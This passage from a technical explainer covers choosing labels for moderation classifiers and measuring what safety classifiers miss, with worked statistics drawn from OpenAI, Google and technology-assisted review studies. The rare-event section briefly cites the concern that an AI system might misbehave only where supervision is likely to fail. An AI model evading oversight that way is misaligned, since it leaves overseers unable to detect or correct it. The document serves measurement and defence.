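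## What have production moderation systems reported?

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed early account of active learning in a live moderation system. It describes the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate scores for sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence.

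Among the user prompts that OpenAI sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved threatening hate. At those rates, finding 100 examples of each by labelling randomly chosen prompts would take about 250,000 labels for self-harm and 590,000 for threatening hate.

### How OpenAI chose what to label

One round of OpenAI's procedure runs like this:

1. Take a large random sample of production traffic, mask personal information and score the sample with the latest classifier.
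2. Select texts from the sample in three parallel streams: some at random, some at random from those scoring above a threshold in a category, and some because their score is closest to 0.5.
3. Combine the streams, group the texts by certain metadata, and resample them with weights proportional to the square root of each group's size.
4. Label the selected texts and retrain the classifier.

Suppose the metadata records which application sent each text, and one application sent 10,000 texts and another sent 100. Weights proportional to size would give the larger application 100 times as many places in the batch, but weights proportional to the square root of size give it only ten times as many. This spreads the labels over more sources, though not necessarily over more kinds of harm. OpenAI didn't try methods that look for varied content, because of the computation they require.

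Only the random stream can include unsafe texts that the classifier confidently scores as safe, and it includes very few. If 500 of the 2,000 labels in a batch went to random texts, those texts would include a self-harm prompt in fewer than one batch in five. OpenAI adjusts the mix of streams over time to suit the traffic and the categories that most need improvement.

### Synthetic examples for the cold start

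OpenAI had trouble finding public data on self-harm and graphic violence, so it used GPT-3 to write the first examples. The template for self-harm specified the kind of injury, the narrator, when it happened, the type of text and the writing level, with details filled in at random. It also required an unrelated word, such as "camera", and banned the phrase "self-harm", presumably to stop the classifier from relying on it.

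Some subcategories still had very few examples after several rounds of active learning. For those, OpenAI had a language model imitate existing examples and sent the results to annotators, which improved the classifier. Adding synthetic text in bulk made the classifier worse. In that test, the synthetic examples outnumbered the labelled data two to one, and their labels came from the prompts or the examples they imitated rather than from someone reading the text.

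Another experiment compared classifiers trained on different sources. The figures are average precision on production traffic.

| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | Plus 60,000 labelled production texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

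The synthetic examples came from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was a demographic group or an object such as a black blanket. They were aimed at hate, so it isn't surprising that they did little for self-harm. The production texts helped most in every row of the table. But OpenAI didn't compare them with 60,000 texts chosen in another way, so the results are better evidence for labelling live traffic than for any selection rule.

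Unlabelled traffic can provide part of the same benefit. Markov and colleagues also trained the classifier to represent public and production texts so similarly that a second network could not easily distinguish them. This raised average precision on self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281 without any production labels. With the 60,000 labelled production texts in the training data, the technique added only 0.011.

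### Active selection compared with random selection

Markov and colleagues tested their selection method by running the procedure once with the three streams and once with random sampling alone. Both runs started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 production texts, and about 2,000 of them were labelled and added to the training set.

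| Category | Share of random texts | Share of actively selected texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | 40% | 12 |

The ratios for the rarest categories are very uncertain. If the shares cover all three rounds, each run had about 6,000 labels. Random selection's 0.03% would then be about two texts, compared with about 40 from active selection. If random selection had found one text, the ratio would have been about 40, and if it had found four, about 10. Using the 0.017% rate from OpenAI's other sample would make the ratio 39.

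Active selection still left most examples of threatening hate in the pool. At a rate between 0.017% and 0.03%, the 500,000 texts that the classifier scored in each round contained roughly 85 to 150 examples, and the selected batch contained about 13. Sexual content was much more common in the batch, appearing in over 60% of the undesired texts that active selection found.

Markov and colleagues also found that, over three rounds, average precision improved more with active selection than with random sampling in every category. They report improvements of up to tenfold for rare categories. A tenfold improvement can still leave a weak detector, for example if average precision rises from 0.03 to 0.3.

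The validation set makes it hard to know how precise these results are. A random sample of its size, about 5,500 production texts, would include two to five texts about self-harm and one or two examples of threatening hate, far too few to measure average precision well. If OpenAI instead added texts found by its own streams, the set would have more examples but might lack the kinds of harm that those streams miss.

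The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from uncertainty sampling, because the high-scoring stream could have found most of the undesired texts. If the three streams were equally large, an overall rate of 40% undesired texts could mean that 78% of the high-scoring texts and 40% of the uncertain ones were undesired. But if half the batch was high-scoring, 40% uncertain and 10% random, the same overall rate could mean that 80% of the high-scoring texts and almost none of the uncertain ones were undesired.

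Random sampling was also a weak baseline here. After three rounds it had added about 200 undesired texts to the training set, while active selection had added about 2,400. Labelling only the highest-scoring texts might have done as well as active selection, though in Mussmann and colleagues' experiments that rule found more matches without producing a better classifier. Markov and colleagues called their strategy quite simple and planned more rigorous comparisons.

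### How OpenAI checked its labels

OpenAI found that auditing randomly chosen labels was inefficient, because nearly all were correct "safe" labels. For each category, the auditors instead review ten random texts that annotators labelled undesired and ten that the classifier scores above 50% probability. OpenAI then calculates the F1 of the annotators' labels, treating the auditors' labels as correct.

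The texts that annotators labelled undesired reveal their false alarms, and the texts that the classifier scored highly reveal some of their misses. An unsafe text that both the annotator and the classifier consider safe can't appear in either group, so this audit probably overstates the annotators' recall. The samples of ten are also small. If annotators label eight out of ten correctly, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

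OpenAI uses a different check to find mistakes already in the training set. It splits the set in half, trains a classifier on each half, and has each classifier score the half it hasn't seen. It then flags texts whose score and label disagree. Auditors review a random sample of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% of that sample is mislabeled, annotators relabel all the flagged texts.

This check catches scattered mistakes but not a consistent misreading of the policy, which would affect both halves of the training set. It will also flag some correct labels on the rarest texts. If the set has only one example of some kind of self-harm, the classifier trained on the half without it may well score it as safe.

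OpenAI also had testers look for weaknesses before each release. They found that the classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets from academic datasets. A separate analysis found that the classifier might flag the phrase "all immigrants" on its own, which appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them undesired. OpenAI responded to such problems by adding synthetic examples and changing the mix of sources.

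### Searching near known misses

*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a more direct way to look for confident misses in images. OpenAI used it while removing violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator, DALL·E 2. OpenAI started with a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, then used two methods to choose more images for labelling.

To reduce false alarms, OpenAI set the classifier's threshold low enough for nearly 100% recall and labelled images that it flagged, most of which were harmless. As OpenAI points out, this does nothing to find violent or sexual images that the classifier misses. For those, it used another procedure:

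1. Train hundreds of versions of the classifier, each without some of the labelled examples.
2. Find the positive examples that the classifier tends to call harmless when it hasn't trained on them.
3. Search hundreds of millions of unlabelled images for the ones that look most like those examples.
4. Label the images that the search finds.

This method resembles AnchorAL, except that the anchors are examples the classifier gets wrong. A kind of harm with only one labelled example is likely to provide an anchor, because every version of the classifier trained without that example has nothing similar to learn from. Annotators receive the anchors' neighbours whatever the classifier's scores, so the batch can include examples that the classifier confidently misclassifies. But a kind of harm with no labelled examples can't provide an anchor.

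OpenAI doesn't report how many missed images the procedure found or compare the procedure with other selection rules. The final filters removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of the removed images were harmless, because OpenAI preferred losing good images to keeping bad ones.

### Google's test with a few hundred expert labels

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google chooses training examples for models that detect unsafe ads. Their illustration is clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of production traffic. The process has six steps:

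1. Give a language model a description of clickbait and have it label a large number of ads.
2. Cluster the ads it calls clickbait, and separately cluster the ads it calls benign.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, find pairs of ads that are very close together but have different labels.
4. Send those pairs to experts. If there are too many, choose the pairs that cover more of the space.
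5. Divide the expert labels at random into a set for testing the model and a set for fine-tuning it.
6. Repeat with the fine-tuned model until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or until it stops improving.

This selection rule uses the model's labels rather than its probabilities, so uniformly overconfident scores wouldn't affect it. But if the model labels every ad in some region benign, no clickbait cluster overlaps that region, and the experts never see those ads.

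Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Google tested two sizes of its Gemini Nano model on a harder and a simpler task. It trained the comparison models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task, about 5% of them positive. It trained the others on about 250 expert-labelled ads for the harder task and 400 to 450 for the simpler one, about 40% of them positive.

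| Agreement with experts (kappa) | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Smaller model, crowdsourced labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Larger model, crowdsourced labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The larger model's agreement with experts rose by 55–65%, with 220 to 400 times fewer labels. The smaller model only matched its earlier performance, but it also needed far fewer labels. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no agreement figures.

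Better selection can't explain all of the improvement, because the labels changed too. Experts replaced crowd workers, and the share of positive examples rose from 5% to 40%. Krause and Chang say their process needs labels with a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably, which suggests that label quality mattered a great deal. Google could separate the two effects by having crowd workers label the selected pairs and experts label a random sample. The random sample would have to be large, since 450 random ads would usually include fewer than five examples of clickbait.

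High-quality labels are scarce. Tian et al. (2026) call the cost of expert labels a persistent bottleneck. They arrange moderation labels in a hierarchy, with the experts who write and interpret the policy at the top and a large workforce of cheaper, less reliable reviewers at the bottom.

Google's test sets also came from the selected pairs, so they measure performance on confusing ads, not on live traffic. Kappa depends heavily on the share of ads that are clickbait. Suppose a detector catches 80% of clickbait and wrongly flags 10% of benign ads. Its kappa is 0.71 if 40% of the ads are clickbait but 0.12 if 1% are. Most benign ads in live traffic are easier to classify than the ones in the test, so the detector would probably flag a smaller share of them, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

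The test sets were also small. With about 150 test labels on the harder task, chance could move a kappa of 0.38 by roughly 0.15 in either direction, which is as large as the reported gain. The gain on the simpler task is more reliable because it was larger and was measured on about 250 test labels.

### A live test of a whole system

*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system for detecting ads that are offensive only next to a particular search, such as an ad for a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone searching for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. Offensive ad-search pairs are so rare that annotators, who saw mostly harmless ones, struggled to stay focused and consistent.

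Google looked for more examples by building a graph that linked ads with similar images and landing pages. An algorithm spread the "offensive" label from ads that people had labelled to the ads linked to them. Google then used the ads that passed a threshold to find borderline pairs, both among ads it had shown and among ads its existing filters had rejected. Using only the ads it had shown would have left out the offensive pairs that those filters already caught.

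Google trained a large Gemini model on several thousand of these pairs that people had labelled. It then used that model to label billions more, and trained a classifier on them that was small enough to run on every search. In a live test, the new classifier reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with the old one, at the same false-alarm rate.

This is strong evidence that the system as a whole improved on live traffic. It doesn't show how much the graph search contributed, because the new classifier also had a different architecture and learned from a larger model's labels. Kumar and colleagues found that a more complex model couldn't make up for poor data. Deeper versions of the old classifier often became more confident in their wrong predictions, and oversampling the rare examples often amplified labeling errors.

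Another Gemini model judged the results of the live test. Google gave it a different architecture from that of the model that labelled the training data, to avoid shared errors. When the judging model and subject-matter experts disagreed on difficult cases, a panel of policy experts agreed with the model more often. Both models are from the Gemini family, so they may still miss some of the same offensive pairs, which the test would count as harmless.

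### Systems described without a test of selection

Other recent accounts describe where training examples come from but don't compare ways to choose them. *BLM-Guard* (2026), which covers short video ads, combines violations that professional moderators confirmed, ads that rule-based systems flagged, and popular ads with few complaints, which serve as compliant examples. The rules will mostly find kinds of violations that somebody has already described. An ad with few complaints may still be a violation, since viewers may not recognise an exaggerated claim about income.

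*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that retrieves similar past cases instead of training a classifier. Each retrieved case votes if it is similar enough to the new item, so choosing which cases to store takes the place of choosing training examples. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases over five rounds, with a double-blind review of a random 10% in each round. New cases from live traffic stay in a separate store until moderators audit a sample and find that the labels agree well enough with their own. When the policy changes, moderators use similarity and keyword searches to find cases the change might affect, then update their labels. A classifier trained on old labels would need a similar correction.

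*RAVEN* (2025), another system for video ads, gets labels from two kinds of human review. Advertisers can appeal when it rejects an ad, which reveals false alarms but not missed violations. Reviewers also check random samples of published ads, which can reveal violations the model passed, including previously unseen kinds. Because of these random checks, the system is not in the apple-tasting setting, where a wrongly passed item never gets a label.

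*RAVEN++* (2025), the successor to *RAVEN*, takes difficult examples that reviewers identify and feeds them back into training. In an online test, precision rose from 82% to 87% and recall from 80% to 85%. The test compared the two complete systems, so it doesn't show how much the reviewers' examples helped.

Pinterest also uses a model's scores to decide which content gets a label, but it does so to estimate how much of what its users view breaks the rules, not to choose training examples. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes daily random samples weighted towards content that looks risky or that many people see.

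## How can one measure what the classifier still misses?

To measure recall, a team has to know how many unsafe outputs the classifier flagged and how many it passed. Reviewers can count the unsafe outputs among those flagged by reading them, but they have read few of the outputs that passed. Labels collected through active learning usually give a wrong estimate of recall when a team reuses them as a test set.

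### Why the training labels can't serve as a test set

The pool in the earlier table of score bands has 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are unsafe. Suppose active learning has produced labels for all 1,540 outputs that scored 0.1 or more, and 804 of these are unsafe. If the classifier flags everything above 0.4, it catches 664 of the 804, so its recall on the labelled outputs is 83%. Its recall on the whole pool is only 66%, because another 196 unsafe outputs scored below 0.1 and have no labels. With the threshold at 0.1, recall on the labelled outputs would be 100% no matter how many unsafe outputs scored below 0.1.

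The bias can also make the recall estimate too low. If the team had labelled only outputs scoring between 0.4 and 0.6, the labels would have left out the unsafe outputs that the classifier catches most easily. With a threshold of 0.5, recall would have been about 55% on the labels and 62% on the pool.

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that weights can remove this bias if, as in importance weighting, every item had some chance of selection. If the selection rule ignores some items completely, the weighted estimate of the average error is too low by the total error on those items divided by the pool size. Here that is 196/100,000, or 0.2 percentage points. This gap is small for an error rate, but it inflates the recall estimate by more than 15 points.

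The classifier also does better on the labels it learned from than on new outputs, and weights can't remove this second bias. A team therefore needs test labels that were not used in training. It can leave the training labels unweighted, since Farquhar and colleagues found that correcting the selection bias helped linear regression but could make neural networks worse.

### What a random check can prove

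Suppose a classifier screens 1,000,000 outputs and flags 10,000, of which 800 are unsafe. Annotators read a random sample of 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged outputs and find none unsafe. If a share p of the unflagged outputs is unsafe, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The 95% upper bound is about 990 missed outputs, so recall could be as low as 800/(800 + 990), or 45%.

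To show 90% recall, the team must show that the classifier missed at most 89 unsafe outputs, a rate of about one in 11,000. To do this, they must label about 33,000 outputs and find none unsafe, which takes roughly 280 hours at thirty seconds each. If the check allows for one unsafe output, they must label about 53,000.

Good detectors will often fail such a check. A classifier with 95% recall misses about 42 unsafe outputs here, and a sample of 33,000 will include at least one of them about three times in four. The classifier needs a recall of about 99% to pass three times in four.

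The bound also covers only the unsafe outputs that annotators would recognise. If they would recognise half of those the classifier misses, the 3,000 labels are consistent with up to 1,980 misses, and recall could be as low as 29%.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) address the same problem for social media in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. The Act, an EU law, requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that it should mean precision and recall. They calculate recall as the number of violations a platform acts on divided by the total number of violations, which is the number of posts times the prevalence of violations. They recommend stratified sampling to estimate that prevalence, because labeling a purely random sample of posts can be so expensive that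 they consider it a disproportionate burden on companies.

### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

Stratified sampling divides the unflagged outputs into bands by score, labels a random sample from each band and adds up the results:

estimated misses = Σ N_h × (share unsafe in the sample from band h)

where N_h is the number of outputs in the band. Each band counts according to its size, however many labels it gets, so the estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor. The best way to divide the labels, called Neyman allocation, gives each band a number proportional to

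N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h))

where p_h is the share of the band that is unsafe. Large bands and mixed bands get the most labels.

Of the 100,000 outputs in the pool, 99,160 score below 0.4. We assume the lowest band splits as shown here. The team has 3,000 labels.

| Score | Outputs | Unsafe | Labels, random sampling | Labels, Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 700 | 140 | 21 | 262 |
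| 0.01 to 0.1 | 5,000 | 150 | 151 | 798 |
| Below 0.01 | 93,460 | 46 | 2,828 | 1,940 |

The true number of misses is 336. Random sampling estimates it with a standard error of about 105, which gives a 95% range for recall of roughly 55% to 84%. With Neyman allocation, the standard error is about 59 and the range is 60% to 75%. Random sampling would need about 9,700 labels to match that precision.

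Nobody knows p_h, the true share of unsafe replies in each band, in advance. If the team uses the classifier's average score in each band instead, an overconfident classifier can leave the lowest band with too few labels. Suppose the average score there is 0.00001 when the true share should be about 0.0005, so the band gets only about 620 labels. Suppose the band also contains 300 replies encouraging self-harm that the classifier scores as safe. The standard error of the estimate then rises to about 229, compared with 145 for simple random sampling. There is also a 10% chance that the 620 labeled replies include nothing unsafe. In that case, the usual formula would give the band a standard error of zero, and the team would report a narrow range around a number that is far too low.

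It is safer to give each band labels in proportion to its size, which does no worse than random sampling, apart from small corrections. According to *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016), the worst case is when the classifier is equally accurate in every band, and the method then matches random sampling. Giving every band the same number of labels has no such guarantee. Another safer option is to divide half the labels by size and half by score. In the example with the hidden replies, this lowers the standard error to about 140, slightly better than random sampling.

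The bands can also be based on whether two models agree. *AB/BA analysis* (2022), a paper on detecting spoken keywords, puts recordings on which two models agree in one band and those on which they disagree in another. In its example, the models disagree on 10% of recordings. The expected error rate is 20% for those recordings and 5% for the rest, so Neyman allocation gives the disagreement band 17% of the labels. An operator could do the same with two guard models, but any unsafe output that both models pass would fall in the larger band, where the models agree.

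In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested these methods on image classifiers. Stratified sampling was about ten times as efficient as random sampling on one dataset, five times on another and no better on a third. Large gains depended on good calibration and accurate predictions of where the classifier would err. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the reliable choice, though Neyman allocation sometimes improves efficiency further. They measured accuracy on fairly common classes, so gains in estimating recall on a rare class could be much smaller.

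They also tested the difference estimator, which starts from the model's prediction of its errors and corrects it with labels. In the pool above, a calibrated classifier's scores on the unflagged outputs add up to about 337, almost exactly the true number of misses. But an unsafe output that the classifier scores at 0.00001 adds almost nothing to the prediction, and only a label on an output of that kind can correct the total. The estimator therefore barely reduces the uncertainty from confident misses.

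### Active testing

Active testing goes further than fixed bands by giving each output its own probability of selection. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced the current form of the method, and Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, made it cheap enough for large models. It uses a second model, the surrogate, to guess where the model under test is wrong:

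1. Show the surrogate a few randomly chosen labelled examples in its prompt.
2. For each item in the pool, calculate the loss that the tested model would have on average if the surrogate's probabilities were right.
3. Draw items at random, with probabilities proportional to that expected loss, and label them.
4. Weight each observed loss to correct for the selection, and take the average.

The weights come from Farquhar and colleagues. If the pool has N items, the team labels M of them, and the m-th item had probability q of being the next one selected, its weight is

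v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

When items are selected uniformly, every weight is 1. For the first of 1,000 labels from a pool of 100,000, an item ten times as likely as average to be selected gets a weight of about 0.11, and an item one-tenth as likely gets about 9.9.

Berrada and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on text classification. Across four tasks and budgets of up to 400 labels, active testing reduced the estimation error by a median of 32%. If the 32% refers to squared error, which was their measure, random sampling would need nearly 50% more labels to reach the same error. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model ten times as large. Estimating the loss entirely from the surrogate's own predictions was usually much less accurate.

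To find the unsafe outputs that a safety classifier misses, the surrogate has to give them a higher probability of being unsafe than the classifier does. Suppose the classifier gives an unsafe reply a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. If the surrogate gives it 50%, the expected loss is about 3.5. If the surrogate also gives it 0.1%, the expected loss is about 0.008, so the reply is over 400 times less likely to be selected. The estimate remains unbiased, but most runs would sample none of these replies and overestimate recall, while a few would sample one and give it a very large weight. A surrogate from a different model family may help. Gemma was a particularly efficient surrogate for Llama models on a harder test of general knowledge.

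Wrong labels can also make the method fail. On a set of film reviews, active testing with the larger surrogate did badly for one model. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 items with the highest loss for that model and found that 75% were mislabeled. Active testing selects such items because they look like the model's mistakes. When unsafe outputs are rare, a safe output that an annotator wrongly labels unsafe can look like a miss by the classifier. In the example above, one such error at a weight of 9.9 would add about 990 to the estimated number of misses.

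A team runs active testing only once, so it also needs an error range from that single run. Berrada and colleagues estimate one by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true estimation error 88% of the time. But if the run finds no misses, resampling can't produce any either, and the range will be far too narrow.

None of these experiments measured recall on a very rare class. The loss was an average over all items, and even the hate-speech dataset was 11% hateful. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) addresses the problem more directly, with a method that updates the selection probabilities as labels arrive and can estimate measures such as F1 and the whole precision-recall curve under extreme class imbalance.

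### Knowing when to stop looking

Lawyers face a similar problem when they must hand over the relevant documents in a large collection. In technology-assisted review, a classifier ranks the documents, reviewers read the top ones, and their labels retrain the classifier. Someone has to decide when the reviewers have found enough relevant documents to stop. In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) show that most stopping rules in use lack a valid guarantee.

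The rule with the strongest guarantee is their Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound, or QBCB:

1. Before the review, label random documents until the sample contains a chosen number of relevant ones, r.
2. Calculate how many of those the review must find, j, from r, the target recall and the confidence level.
3. Run the review in any order, using different reviewers, so that the sample doesn't influence them.
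4. Stop when the review has found j of the r documents.

To show at least 80% recall with 95% confidence, the review must have found all 14 relevant documents in a random sample of 14, 28 in a sample of 30, or 135 in a sample of 158. If the review had found less than 80% of all relevant documents, the chance that it had found all 14 in the smallest sample would be below 0.8^14, or 4.4%.

An operator could set a classifier's threshold by lowering it until the classifier flags a required number of the unsafe outputs found by random sampling. Showing 90% recall requires at least 29 such outputs, and the classifier must flag all of them. At 0.1% prevalence, finding 29 takes about 29,000 labels, which is about as many as checking the unflagged outputs would take.

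| Rule | When the review stops | What it certifies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| QBCB | It has found j of r sampled relevant documents | Recall of at least the target, with the stated confidence | A random sample, correct labels on it, and r fixed in advance |
| Quantile point estimate | It has found slightly more of the sample than the target share | An estimate of recall at the target, with no confidence level | The same |
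| Target rule | It has found all ten sampled documents | About 74% recall with 95% confidence | The same, so one wrong label can greatly prolong the review |
| Repeated checks | A random check of unread documents finds none | Nothing valid after the first check | That earlier failed checks don't matter |
| Countdown | It has found as many documents as a sample predicted | Nothing | That the predicted total is exact |
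| Knee and Quant | The rate of finds drops, or a model estimates that recall is high enough | Nothing | That the usual pattern, or the model, holds for this collection |

Repeating a check until the classifier passes is a tempting mistake for a safety team, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose 0.1% of unflagged outputs are unsafe, and the classifier passes if a random sample of 3,000 contains none of them. This happens about 5% of the time. If the team retrains the classifier after each failure but the retraining changes little, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 40%. A team that plans to check repeatedly has to allow for this in advance.

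Stopping rules that don't guarantee a level of recall can still be useful. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports that, of the rules tested, a version of Quant came closest to the target recall. But Quant relies on a model to estimate how many relevant documents remain, so a group of relevant documents that the model scores near zero would barely affect the estimate.

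Sample size also affects how much work the review takes. In one of the categories tested by Lewis and colleagues, using 30 relevant documents instead of 14 cut the most work needed in any of 100 trials by a factor of 14, because small samples often made the review continue far beyond the target. For a category with a prevalence of 0.24%, the smallest sample took the least work, because each relevant document in the sample meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones, and the review itself found everything quickly. Unsafe outputs are about as rare, but they may be much harder to find.

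### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

Researchers have also tried to estimate how often a model produces a rare output without waiting for it to appear in a random sample. One reason to want such estimates, according to *Probabilistic Methods*, part of AISI's research agenda, is that an AI system trying to subvert supervision might misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision is likely to fail.

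Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a particular query. They alter its internal activations to create an unsafe version, sample replies from that version and weight each harmful reply by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose 200 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of those 200 was 4,000 times as likely under that version as under the original model. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/4,000, so the estimated probability of a harmful reply from the original model is (200 × 1/4,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. Random sampling from the original model would take about 10,000 replies to find one harmful one.

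In tests on 313 harmful requests and five small open models, the estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Ordinary sampling used 10,000 replies per request, so the comparison can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once when asked 10,000 times per request.

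An operator could use this method to estimate misses directly, by counting only the replies that a trusted judge labels unsafe and the classifier passes. The judge would be the weak point, because the estimate leaves out any kind of harm it doesn't recognise. Angell and colleagues used an automated judge. The method also gives a probability for one request at a time, so the operator would need a representative sample of requests to estimate misses across live traffic.

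Methods for estimating much lower probabilities have worked only in very simple settings. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often random inputs make a small transformer choose a particular next token. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times. Searching for inputs that produce the token worked best. Extrapolating from the model's internal activations did less well, but it doesn't require finding such an input, which could matter if misbehaviour is very hard to trigger. Wu and Hilton point out that their inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and that they studied single-token outputs while real dangers involve long ones.

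Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the search methods often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The main extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method, which explores the space of activations in stages, had less bias, but its errors varied more between tokens. It scored better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, while the older extrapolation method scored better when underestimates counted for much more. A safety team would probably prefer the scoring that gives underestimates more weight, since an estimate of zero for a real failure is the worst possible result. All the language models tested had at most four layers.

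### Recall for each kind of unsafe output

An overall recall figure can hide a kind of harm that the classifier misses completely, but measuring recall separately for each kind takes far more labels. If 0.1% of outputs are unsafe and one kind makes up a tenth of those, it appears once in 10,000 outputs. Showing 90% recall for that kind at 95% confidence takes 29 random examples of it, which means labeling about 290,000 outputs. If ten such kinds are each tested this way, the chance that at least one recall claim is wrong could be as high as 40%. Keeping that chance to 5% takes about 51 examples of each kind, or roughly 510,000 labels in all. Most teams will be able to do this only for the kinds they consider most dangerous.

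A team can't estimate recall for a kind of harm that nobody has defined, because annotators can't count examples of it. An overall estimate from a random sample includes undefined kinds if annotators recognise the outputs as unsafe, but the sample may contain no examples of a rare kind. If the classifier passes 20 outputs of some kind in the million above, a random check of 33,000 unflagged outputs has about an even chance of including none of them. If the policy doesn't cover that kind, annotators will mark those outputs safe, and more labels won't help. A team should therefore keep its random samples so that annotators can reread them when someone identifies a new kind of harm.
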